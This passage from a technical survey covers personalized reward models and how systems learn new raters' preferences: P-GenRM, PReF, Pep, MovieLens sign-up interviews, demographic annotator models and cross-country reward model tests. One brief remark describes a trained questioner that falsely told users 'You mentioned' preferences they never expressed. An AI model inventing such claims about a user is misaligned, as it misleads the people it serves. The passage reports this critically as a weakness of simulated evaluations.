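P-GenRM is trained in three stages. First, OpenAI's o3 writes example analyses using both the rater's history and any wishes the rater has stated, and P-GenRM learns to imitate a filtered selection of them. The second stage is reinforcement learning, where the model gets only the history. It earns 1 point for scoring the preferred response higher, plus up to half a point if a judge model finds that its analysis covers the rater's stated wishes. If a rater has stated none, a language model supplies a plausible list. The third stage gradually adds harder pairs and rewards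 only correct predictions.

On PersonalRewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for the pooled model. This result is better than SynthesizeMe's, though the standard error on Chatbot Arena is nearly 2 points for each model.

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. After the first stage alone, P-GenRM scored 66.8% and 57.1%, below the pooled model on both datasets. So writing personas and rubrics was not enough, and the model also had to learn which analyses lead to correct predictions. It presumably also learned what most of these raters like, as a pooled model does. Testing the finished model without the rater's history would have separated this general knowledge from personalization, but Zhang and colleagues did not run that test.

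At test time, P-GenRM can also use the preferences of similar users, as in collaborative filtering. Zhang and colleagues sort past preference analyses into 50 clusters, each with a prototype that represents a typical taste. The system assigns a new rater to the nearest prototype and finds the most similar users in that cluster. It scores the responses for each of those users, averages the scores, and adds the result to the average score from several analyses of the rater's own history.

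| Analyses used for each prediction | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of the rater | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 of the rater | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 of the rater | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 of the rater, 8 of similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 of the rater, 16 of similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 of similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding eight similar users helped about as much as adding 16 more analyses of the rater's own history, but the benefit disappeared with 16 similar users. Using similar users alone did no better than the pooled model on Chatbot Arena and much worse on PRISM, so the clusters are a poor substitute for data from the rater.

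P-GenRM also needs a minimum amount of that data. On Chatbot Arena, versions that used one, two, three and four past choices scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5%. Predicting what most people like should score about 67%, so a developer with fewer than three choices from a rater should use the pooled model. It is hard to see why P-GenRM doesn't at least match that score with one or two choices, or why a third choice adds 8 points and a fourth adds nothing.

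### What a written profile makes possible

Text can describe tastes that a fixed set of basis rewards leaves out. For example, if a rater cares about citations, their profile can include a preference for sources. A capable language model can already interpret that preference, though it still has to assess whether the sources are good.

A profile also doesn't have to come from comparisons. When Nam and colleagues gave PLUS only past prompts and the responses raters had chosen, without the rejected ones, accuracy with two types of rater fell by only about a point, to 68.3%. A new rater could even write the profile before making any comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that adding participants' stated wishes about style to o3's prompt raised its accuracy on a sample of PRISM from 62.4% to 64.2%, about as much as adding an inferred persona. With o3 as the judge, P-GenRM's prompt scored 63.9%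 on PRISM and SynthesizeMe's scored 58.5%. Stated wishes may explain part of this gap, because P-GenRM's prompt can include them, along with ratings of individual qualities, and SynthesizeMe uses neither.

Profiles work with closed models, whose weights a developer cannot change. SynthesizeMe's prompts improved the judge in 12 of 14 tests with Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. PLUS's summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new PRISM participants from 65.9% to 72.1%. The stronger GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without the summaries, which is higher than GPT-4o scored with them.

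A person can read a written profile and correct it, which they could not do with a list of 512 numbers. Nam and colleagues propose letting users edit their summaries, but did not test how much this would improve predictions.

### Guesswork, stereotypes and cost

A readable profile may still be wrong or too vague to be useful. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether personas matched what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model. Personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model matched the right person 56% of the time and a randomly chosen person 46% to 47% of the time. Much of their content would evidently fit almost anyone. One of PLUS's summaries is similarly vague, describing a preference for "a balanced response between detail and brevity".

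The evidence about a new rater often fits several descriptions, so the profile depends on who writes it. Ryan and colleagues had ten language models write personas for the same PRISM participant, who had asked about a kale salad, a television series and organized religion. Llama 70B described someone who likes detailed information and friendly, enthusiastic language, while Gemini 2.5 Flash described a pragmatic person who dislikes wordy explanations. A judge could reach opposite verdicts depending on which persona it read.

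Language models also fill gaps in a rater's description with stock details. One example persona in SynthesizeMe's instructions is of a thoughtful person in their "late 20s to early 30s", but the reasoning behind it mentions only a taste for detailed answers about meditation, music and moral responsibility, none of which indicates an age. The tuned instructions for the 70-billion-parameter model, which apply to every user, call for a persona that acknowledges "the user's struggles with pessimism and hopelessness". The tuning process had apparently copied one person's troubles into them. A judge that assumes a 30-year-old or a discouraged person wants a certain kind of answer is then applying a stereotype to somebody who may not fit the description.

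Other tests have found little benefit from personas. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* used a SynthesizeMe judge to pick the best of 64 candidate reviews for a user. The judge achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and a judge without the persona did no worse. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a similar judge built on a small Qwen model scored 49.9% on a headline-writing task. Both studies measured quality by word overlap with what the user had written, which is a poor guide to what a person would like to read. Still, these judges showed almost no sign of recognizing an individual's style.

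The form of the text seems to matter. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, in which one meets a user's known criteria and the other deliberately does not. Adding the user's past questions to a reward model's prompt lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned that history into likely criteria for the current question, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. That model had learned from the real criteria for about 24,000 questions, data that few developers would have. A reward model trained with SynthesizeMe beat the pooled model by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. VPL, which uses a numerical code, gained 6 to 10 points in two subject areas and lost 1 in the third.

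A system may be able to describe a rater in both words and numbers. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write profiles that are useful both to a language model, which reads them, and to a recommender system, which converts them into vectors.

Text descriptions are also slower to use. SynthesizeMe may need up to about 100 model calls to prepare a prompt for a rater with seven comparisons, but it can then reuse the prompt. P-GenRM writes a new analysis for every prediction. On eight GPUs, it took 14 minutes to complete the Chatbot Arena test with one analysis per prediction, and 23 minutes with 16 analyses of the rater and 8 of similar users. In *Test-Time Personalization*, a persona judge took 1.63 seconds to pick the best of 30 candidates, while a trained personalized reward model took 0.05 seconds. Speed matters most in reinforcement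 learning, where a reward model may have to score millions of responses.

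## Choosing which questions to ask a new rater

Most tests of personalized reward models use whatever comparisons a new rater happens to have made. A system that can choose the comparisons may need fewer of them. Nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a garbled one, so asking a rater to choose between them reveals little about that rater. A better question would pair a brief answer with a thorough one that is equally accurate, because people disagree about which is better. Researchers call this active learning, and they applied it to recommender systems long before anyone personalized a reward model.

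### Films that new users can rate

In *Getting to Know You* (2002), Rashid, Albert and colleagues compared six ways of choosing films for new MovieLens users to rate. They point out that asking whether someone likes vanilla ice cream is nearly useless because most people do, and so is asking whether someone liked Burkina Faso, because most people have never been there.

Two of the six methods were mostly random. One picked any films at all, and the other, which MovieLens then used, put one popular film on each page of random ones. A third method showed the films with the most ratings. A fourth showed those with the highest entropy, a measure of disagreement:

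entropy = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of a film's ratings that were k stars. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same rating, and 1 bit if half the users give one star and half give five. The fifth method multiplied entropy by popularity, since a user who has not seen a film cannot rate it. The sixth method was personalized. Once a user had rated a film, it showed other films that people who had seen that film tend to have seen.

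Rashid and colleagues first tested the methods on 7,335 existing users, hiding their ratings and revealing only those for the films each method showed. Entropy alone did worst. In a pilot of that method with live users, two people had to look through several hundred films each before they found ten to rate. The personalized method found the most films that users could rate, but 57 ratings collected this way gave predictions only about as accurate as 8 ratings of random films. The researchers suggest that the method kept asking about similar films, so that a *Star Trek* fan would rate one *Star Trek* film after another when the first rating was enough to predict the rest. Popularity multiplied by entropy gave the most accurate predictions, with popularity alone close behind.

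They then tried three of the methods on people joining MovieLens, who had to rate ten films to finish signing up. People who declined to take part in the experiment got the site's existing method.

| Method | Average pages of ten films | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 1.9 | 10 of 91 |
| Personalized | 2.3 | 10 of 92 |
| Popularity (logarithm) × entropy | 4.0 | 13 of 92 |
| Existing method, mostly random | 7.0 | 16 of 76 |

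Rashid and colleagues conclude that designers must trade effort against accuracy. They say the personalized method saves effort, multiplying popularity by entropy improves accuracy, and popularity alone is a good compromise. The evidence that multiplying by entropy improves accuracy is incomplete. The original product chose almost the same films as popularity alone, so they replaced popularity with its logarithm for the live test. That version doubled the number of pages, but they never measured its accuracy.

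The Burkina Faso problem is much less serious for reward models, because the system can show a rater both responses in full. The system can therefore choose questions mainly by how informative they are.

### An interview that branches

Functional matrix factorization, which Zhou, Yang and Zha introduced in 2011, arranges the questions in a decision tree, so each question after the first depends on the user's earlier answers. Showing everyone the most popular films ignores those answers. An example in Navarro's slides on the method, *Functional Matrix Factorizations for Cold-Start Recommendation*, begins with *Lethal Weapon 4*. The next question is about *Taxi Driver* for users who like it, *My Favorite Year* for those who dislike it, and *The Ice Storm* for those who don't know it.

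Every node of the tree has a latent profile, a vector that replaces the user vector p_u of ordinary matrix factorization. User u's answers a_u lead to a node with profile T(a_u), and the predicted rating of film i is q_i · T(a_u). The profile becomes more specific with each answer, and two users who give the same answers get the same predictions.

Training alternates between fitting the film vectors by least squares, with the tree fixed, and rebuilding the tree from the top, with the film vectors fixed. At each node, the algorithm tries every film as the next question. For each film, it divides the training users into those who liked the film, disliked it or never rated it, and finds the best profile for each group. It keeps the film that gives the lowest total squared error. A film that everyone likes leaves nearly all the users who know it in one group, so it is rarely chosen. Nodes deep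 in the tree have few training users, so a penalty pulls each node's profile towards that of the node above.

On MovieLens, the method's root mean square error was 0.951 stars after three questions. An earlier decision tree needed six questions to match that. Four more questions reduced the method's error only to 0.941. The researchers simulated these interviews by taking answers from ratings that users had already given and treating a missing rating as "unknown".

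In *Learning Multiple-Question Decision Trees for Cold-Start Recommendation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2013) report that more than 80% of users often answer "unknown" at each question. They designed trees that show up to four films on a screen, so a user is more likely to know at least one. They also found that trees that showed one film at a time stopped improving after six or seven questions, because too few training users remained at each node.

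One unusual rating can also send a user down a wrong path in a decision tree, from which the interview never recovers, as *High Accuracy and Low Regret for User-Cold-Start Using Latent Bandits* (2023) points out. Using comparisons doesn't remove this problem. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) builds trees from pairs of items, but these trees still commit to a branch after each answer.

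### PReF: asking where the weights are least certain

PReF, which scores responses with a weighted sum of basis rewards, keeps a running estimate of the new rater's weights and chooses the comparison that would test it most. Let d be the list of differences between two responses' basis rewards. The uncertainty about that pair is

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = βI + Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons the rater has already answered, p_s is the probability that the current weights give to the rater's choice in comparison s, and β is the strength of the penalty on the weights. H measures how thoroughly the answers have tested each direction. Up to a constant, the formula gives the model's largest possible error in the score gap, given the weights that remain plausible.

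Suppose the basis rewards measure conciseness and formality, and β is 1. The rater has answered one question, which compared two responses that differed by 2 points in conciseness but were equally formal. The fitted model gives the rater's choice a probability of 74%, so H is 1.77 for conciseness and still 1 for formality.

| How the next pair differs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 2 points in conciseness | 1.50 |
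| 2 points in formality | 2.00 |
| 0.2 points in formality | 0.20 |

PReF would ask about formality next, using two responses that differ clearly in how formal they are. Instead of searching for a suitable pair, it can also have a language model write two responses that differ mainly in the least tested direction.

However, PReF doesn't use what the seen raters' weights show about typical tastes, so H is the same in every direction before the first answer. PReF may therefore use a question on a basis reward that measures something everybody wants, such as accuracy. The criterion also favours large differences, which can be hard to judge. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or entirely dissimilar, and their own method for choosing questions accounts for this.

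Shenfeld and colleagues say that PReF can determine a new rater's weights with 10 to 20 questions. Their main evidence comes from simulated raters, each with two traits, such as a taste for concise or humorous answers. Personalized responses beat the initial model's responses 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20, so most of the benefit came from the first 5. In another simulation, 15 chosen questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

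Real raters are likely to need more questions than these simulated ones, which have only 84 possible pairs of traits. In principle, seven perfectly informative yes-or-no answers could tell all 84 apart. The volunteers who mostly preferred PReF's responses to GPT-4o's each answered 15 chosen questions, but they were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The study had no group that answered random questions or fewer questions, so it shows that 15 answers can be enough to produce responses people like, but not that choosing the questions helped.

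### Pep: predicting preferences it never asks about

A system can also ask people directly what they want. Pep (Preference Elicitation with Priors) does this with questions such as how much a user wants a conversational tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom also developed LoRe, describe the difficulty in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* as finding the right questions. A single task may involve 20 to 30 possible preferences, but a typical user cares about only two to four of them, and Pep has five questions to find them.

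Before the first question, Pep therefore learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. After each answer, it uses these correlations to update its estimate of the new user's preferences by Bayes' rule, without further training. In the simplest version, every user belongs to one of several types.

Suppose there are two types, with invented numbers. Casual users make up 60% of the population. Of these, 90% want a conversational tone and 20% want formal definitions. The other 40% are formal users, of whom 20% want a conversational tone and 80% want formal definitions. Before any questions, the chance that a new user wants formal definitions is

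0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%

The system asks about tone, and the user does not want a conversational one. A casual user would give this answer 10% of the time and a formal user 80% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives

P(formal type | answer) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 84%

The chance that the user wants formal definitions is now 0.16 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.8, or about 71%. The system has learned something about definitions without asking about them. If the user had wanted a conversational tone, the chance would have fallen to 28%.

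Pep can use the same numbers to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in the entropy of its probability distribution over user types.

| Question | Casual users who say yes | Formal users who say yes | Information about type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the answer be accurate? | 99% | 99% | 0 bits |
| Do you want jokes? | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
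| Do you want formal definitions? | 20% | 80% | 0.27 bits |
| Do you want a conversational tone? | 90% | 20% | 0.39 bits |

The answer to the question about jokes is the hardest to predict, but it shows only whether this user wants jokes, whereas the answer to the question about tone also helps to predict other preferences. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies the same principle to comparisons of screen designs, choosing the comparisons most likely to show which past users a new user resembles.

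For their main results, Bose and colleagues replaced the types with linear regression, which predicts each preference from those the user has already revealed. A language model then wrote a response to suit the predicted profile. They compared this method with an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose which questions to ask. On their scale, a response written with no information about the user's preferences scores 0%, and one written with the full list scores 100%.

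| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences for the task | 0 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% | 68.5% |
| Pep | 5 | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

Pep scored 80.8% against 68.5% for reinforcement learning, with 3 to 5 times fewer interactions. But a system that asked nothing and assumed average preferences would also have beaten reinforcement learning, by 7 points, and Pep's five questions added about 5 more. A later version of the paper, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, renames the method CAPE and reports 2.5 times fewer interactions for mathematics, 7 times fewer for medicine and more than 15 times fewer for the other two subjects. The largest of these ratios are weak evidence of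 how well Pep chooses questions, because they come from the subjects where reinforcement learning fell furthest below the no-question baseline.

Reinforcement learning did badly because it received only one score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had helped. With 20 possible preferences to ask about, a model can choose and order five questions in about 1.9 million ways. The trained model settled on a fixed routine. On one medical task it asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, and on mathematics it never changed its next question in response to an answer. Pep changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time.

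Even so, choosing the questions contributed little. Five chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between average preferences and the full list, and five random ones closed 21%, so choosing saved about one question per user. When the researchers removed the correlations between preferences, extra questions barely improved on the average. Choosing helped more in PReF, where it cut the number of questions by more than half. Random selection probably wastes fewer questions in Pep because each is about a single preference, while a random pair of responses in PReF may differ in several ways at once or hardly at all.

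Language models played all the users who answered Pep's questions, each with a persona and a list of preferences, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. These simulated users answered consistently and cooperatively, which can conceal serious faults. One questioner trained by reinforcement learning began its questions with "You mentioned" and then cited preferences the user had never expressed. The simulated user went along with it, but a real person would probably have objected. Pep also needs complete profiles from many people before it can learn the correlations, and each real person would have to answer dozens of questions to provide one.

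### Drop-out, mistakes and unformed preferences

Every question risks losing the user. GroupLens reports that the old MovieLens sign-up, which required 15 ratings, took over five minutes and that some people left before reaching the home page. The group replaced it with a choice between groups of films, each described by three titles and three tags. This took less than half the time, and users found their first recommendations more useful. Predictions of star ratings became slightly less accurate because the new method didn't measure how generously each person rated. That loss would not matter for predicting comparisons.

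Comparing AI responses is slower than rating films. Sun and colleagues timed 76 people, who took 4.4 seconds to answer a like-or-dislike question about one film and 10.4 seconds to answer a screen of four films. A rater who has to read two paragraphs might need 30 seconds per comparison. At that rate, PReF's 15 questions would take seven and a half minutes.

A service could avoid a separate interview by collecting comparisons during ordinary use. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) simulates a platform that answers each new prompt with two responses, one from the language model predicted to suit the user best and one from another model picked at random. After ten comparisons, the platform had closed 29% of the gap between serving the average user's taste and serving each user with exact knowledge of their taste. This is much slower than PReF's simulations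 suggest, though the platform was designed to serve good responses as well as to learn.

Real raters also make mistakes and change their minds, and Bayes' rule can allow for this. If the system in the example assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, the answer about tone raises the chance that the user wants formal definitions to 64% instead of 71%, and later answers can still reverse the conclusion. The assumed error rate has to be realistic, because a rate that is too low gives careless answers too much weight, and one that is too high means the system needs more questions.

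Preferences that people cannot state are harder to deal with. Bose and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman who asks what to take for a headache. She should avoid ibuprofen, but if she doesn't know that, she can't say she wants an answer that takes her pregnancy into account, so the system has to know enough to ask. Asking badly can also make responses worse. In an evaluation they cite, 29% of leading models' attempts to learn a user's preferences produced responses that suited the user less well than generic ones.

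In other cases, people don't form a preference until someone asks about it. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), 30 people taught a system to judge either whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully or what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. Participants first critiqued varied examples. A language model then guessed which features mattered to them and suggested other features, and participants explained whether the model was right. Finally, the system asked about the example it was least sure how to judge.

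The resulting judge model was 9% to 12% more accurate than one built with the same methods of choosing examples but without the discussion. Some of that improvement may come from having more text about each person. The participants also labelled the test scenarios after the discussion, which may have changed their preferences as well as revealing them.

A conversation before the first comparison can also supply a starting point. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* tests this on rental homes, using a language model to interview each user. Predictions were worse than with a fixed prior when the language model set the user's weights directly. When the system instead treated the interview as uncertain evidence and built a probabilistic prior from it, pairwise accuracy was 25% better.

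## Raters from groups missing from the training data

Well-chosen questions are less useful when a whole group, such as a country, an age group or a profession, is missing from the training data. A developer may also have to release a system before anyone in the group has supplied a comparison, and would then want to predict the members' preferences from what is known about the group.

### The same responses with different answers

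Suppose raters under 40 prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, and older raters prefer it 30% of the time. If 90% of the training raters are under 40, the share of comparisons that favour A is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%

A pooled model trained on this data should predict A. If 80% of the system's users turn out to be over 40, the share falls to

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%

The model should now predict B, even though the prompt and responses are the same. More comparisons from the original raters would not help, because they would only refine the 75% estimate. Statisticians call this kind of change concept shift, as distinct from covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. A system that looks for unusual text can't detect concept shift.

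The mix of raters can also vary within a dataset. When several people label each text and developers keep the majority's label, different people may be in the majority on different texts, so the labels can be inconsistent even if every rater is consistent. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, found correlational evidence that this matters. Language models given example labels for emotions and moral judgments tended to match individual raters better than they matched the combined labels.

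### Models of individual raters

Research on toxicity, sentiment and other subjective judgments offers several ways to model raters separately. These models predict the label a particular person will give a text, such as a toxicity rating from 1 to 5 for a comment.

*You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives each rater two vectors. The annotator embedding is learned separately for each person, like the user vector in matrix factorization. The annotation embedding is the average of the vectors for the labels the person gave to other texts, so it differs between someone who usually answers "negative" and someone who usually answers "neutral". The model adds both to its representation of the text. A new rater's first few labels would be enough to compute an annotation embedding, but it reflects only how often the rater uses each label, not which texts received it. It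 would be useless for comparisons, where choosing the first or second response means nothing by itself.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a text and lets the developer decide whose predictions count, for example by specifying a jury that is half women. Its network takes the text and the rater's identity and group memberships as input.

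Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, argue that a single network tends to blur the differences between groups. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts, meaning that it contains several small networks and uses only some of them for each prediction. A gate reads the text, the rater's vector and the rater's demographics, and gives each expert j a weight p_j. The model keeps the two or three experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

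h = Σ p_j f_j(x)

A final layer turns h into a rating. The model has as many experts as demographic groups, but nobody assigns an expert to a group. Training encourages the experts to specialize, and Xu and colleagues found that different experts became more active for different groups.

In November 2026, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, proposed a model called SAJ-MTL that needs to know only a rater's group. It has a vector e and a prediction head g for each group of raters, a, and for each group that a comment may target, t:

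z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t

score = g_a(z) + g_t(z)

Here h(x) represents the text. Adding the two parts keeps the model small, since four rater groups and four targets require eight heads instead of 16, one for each pair. After training, the developer decides how much each group's view should count. In the tests, only the targeted group's view counted. On a hate speech dataset, SAJ-MTL scored 0.65 in macro F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that received the rater's group as text scored 0.55.

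The models differ in what they can use when the rater is new.

| Model | New rater from a familiar group | Rater from a missing group |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator embeddings | Text only, until the rater labels something | Text only, until the rater labels something |
| Jury learning | Text and group memberships | Text and any memberships shared with seen raters |
| DEM-MoE | Text and demographics | Text and any demographics shared with seen raters |
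| SAJ-MTL | Text and group | Text and predictions borrowed from other groups |

None of these designs has learned anything about the missing group itself. Gupta and colleagues left Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander groups out of their hate speech experiment because the data were too sparse, but a cold-start method would be most useful for groups with sparse data.

The published tests also provide little evidence about new raters from familiar groups. Xu and colleagues tested DEM-MoE on new texts, but 40% to 92% of the raters, depending on the dataset, were also in the training data. The overlap was lowest in a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, where DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group. This is weak evidence that demographics can help with new raters, because the reported errors combine new raters with those seen in training.

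### Testing whether demographics help

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested new raters separately. They combined five datasets in which Americans had judged the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. The combined data contained about 147,000 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people.

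The researchers added a prediction layer like those in reward models to the language model Llama 3 8B, then fine-tuned it. They compared four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with the rater's ID number, and the text with both the demographics and the ID number. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and averaged the macro F1 scores, which weight every rating level equally.

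The study split the data in two ways. The instance split put about 70% of the texts in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the test set, with the same raters throughout. The annotator split divided the raters in these proportions, so every test rater was new. But most of the texts also appeared in training with other people's ratings, including 1,991 of the 1,993 texts on the intimacy task.

With familiar raters, adding demographics gave a small but consistent improvement over the text alone. Adding the rater's identification number gave a much larger improvement, and adding both was not substantially better than adding the number alone. With new raters, all four versions performed about equally well. The model had never seen these raters' identification numbers, so only demographics could have helped, and they added almost nothing.

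To find out why demographics had helped with familiar raters, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters with unique combinations of attributes to raters with common ones. The improvement came mostly from the unique profiles, and there was no consistent gain for the common ones. On the intimacy task, for instance, only one rater was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less, so his profile identified him as surely as an ID number would. Sixteen raters, by contrast, were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. The model had evidently used demographics to recognize individuals rather than to learn how groups differ.

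Groups can judge differently even when knowing a rater's group does not improve pairwise accuracy. If 70% of one group and 60% of another prefer response A, the best prediction is A for both groups. Knowing the group improves accuracy only when it changes which response the rater is more likely to prefer. The model may also have had too few raters to learn from, since the annotator split left only 86 training raters for the safety task and about 180 each for intimacy and offensiveness.

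Orlikowski and colleagues cite two other studies that reached different conclusions. In a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while rater ID numbers made them worse. In a small study of sexism by Jiang and colleagues, attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. A new rater's answers to a few questions about attitudes might therefore be more useful than demographic information.

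The annotator split was random, so the training and test raters had a similar demographic mix. Ratings from a missing group are harder to predict. If a model cannot use a rater's age after training on ratings from many people of that age, it is unlikely to do better after training on none. The study did not test whether country, religion or profession would be more informative.

### Why new raters seemed to cost little

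Deng and colleagues sound more optimistic, reporting that unfamiliar raters caused little or no loss of performance on four of their five larger datasets. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, with and without annotator embeddings.

| Task | Seen raters, text only | Seen raters, with embedding | New raters, text only | New raters, with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
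| Emotions | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Humour | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Inference | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

The loss is small only in comparison with a model that ignores who the rater is. On the emotions task, an annotator embedding improved accuracy by 7 points for seen raters but reduced it by about 1 point for new ones, so the whole benefit of personalization disappeared. The two studies therefore agree that what a model learns about particular people does not carry over to new raters, although Deng and colleagues asked whether the added components do much harm and Orlikowski and colleagues asked whether they help.

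Sentiment was the exception, with annotator embeddings lowering the score by 3 points and annotation embeddings lowering it by 7. A system that uses these embeddings should therefore be able to switch them off for raters it has no data on.

### Reward models tested in other countries

Toxicity ratings are only indirect evidence about reward models. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) used PRISM to test reward models more directly. They measured the accuracy of two existing models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the larger Tülu 3, on participants from seven countries. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model on 85% of a country's participants and tested it on the rest.

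| Country | OpenAssistant, original | OpenAssistant, fine-tuned | Tülu 3, original | Tülu 3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 61.5% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
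| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

Local data improved the small model by 3.6 points on average and the larger one by only 0.3. Both original models did little better than chance for Mexico, which looks like a clear failure, but the samples are small. Some countries in the study had just over 20 participants, and 15% of a group that size is about three people.

The small model's gain may not reflect national taste, either, because fine-tuning on Chilean participants also teaches a model about the value-laden and controversial conversations in PRISM. A fairer test would include a copy fine-tuned on the same number of comparisons from a different country, but the baselines have no such copy. The baselines also omit the United States and Britain, which Oh and colleagues treat as the majority, so the table cannot show whether the original models performed worse for these seven countries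 than for those two.

*PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled reward model trained on 1,113 PRISM participants from many countries reached 64.0% accuracy on 278 other participants. Tülu 3 came within about 1.5 points of that score without any fine-tuning on PRISM. The test pairs differ, so the exact gap means little, but a strong general model evidently predicts much of what a model trained on the right population would. The choice of general model still matters, because *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found statistically significant differences between reward models in how well they aligned with opinions in PRISM.

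*WorldPM* (2025) describes separate models trained on preferences from StackExchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated AI responses, with each model tested on the other sources. Among the models trained on forum data, the StackExchange model transferred best. This is encouraging for developers who want to use another community's data, but it does not isolate the effect of changing raters, because the forums differ in their questions as well as their users.

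Comparisons between language communities have the same problem. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), four conventional reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy on English and Chinese writing preferences, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. One of them scored 18% on Chinese poetry and 62% on role-playing, so the kind of writing had a large effect regardless of the readers' language.

Experts may also disagree with other raters for reasons unrelated to taste. A doctor may reject an answer because it is wrong, even if patients like it. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further. More comparisons from laypeople would then be a poor substitute for a few from experts, but this doesn't show how well a model trained on laypeople's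 choices predicts experts' choices.

### Preferences that the responses never reveal

Recruiting people from a missing group may not be enough if the responses they compare are too similar. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to everyday prompts. Three of the responses differed along a dimension of human values, such as traditional versus secular. In one of the paper's examples, a user is struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one.

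Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality only roughly predicts what a person wants. The responses of 21 language models varied much less. In English, they almost always expressed secular values and emphasized self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the US participants' preferences. When a model wrote four responses to the same prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. A religious rater who is shown four secular responses cannot express a preference for a religious one, no matter how many such comparisons they make.

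Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn these preferences even from the responses in PRISM. To address this, they asked one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons from the five countries. For a developer entering a new market, the choice of responses shown to raters may matter as much as the choice of raters.

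### Reweighting and the data it needs

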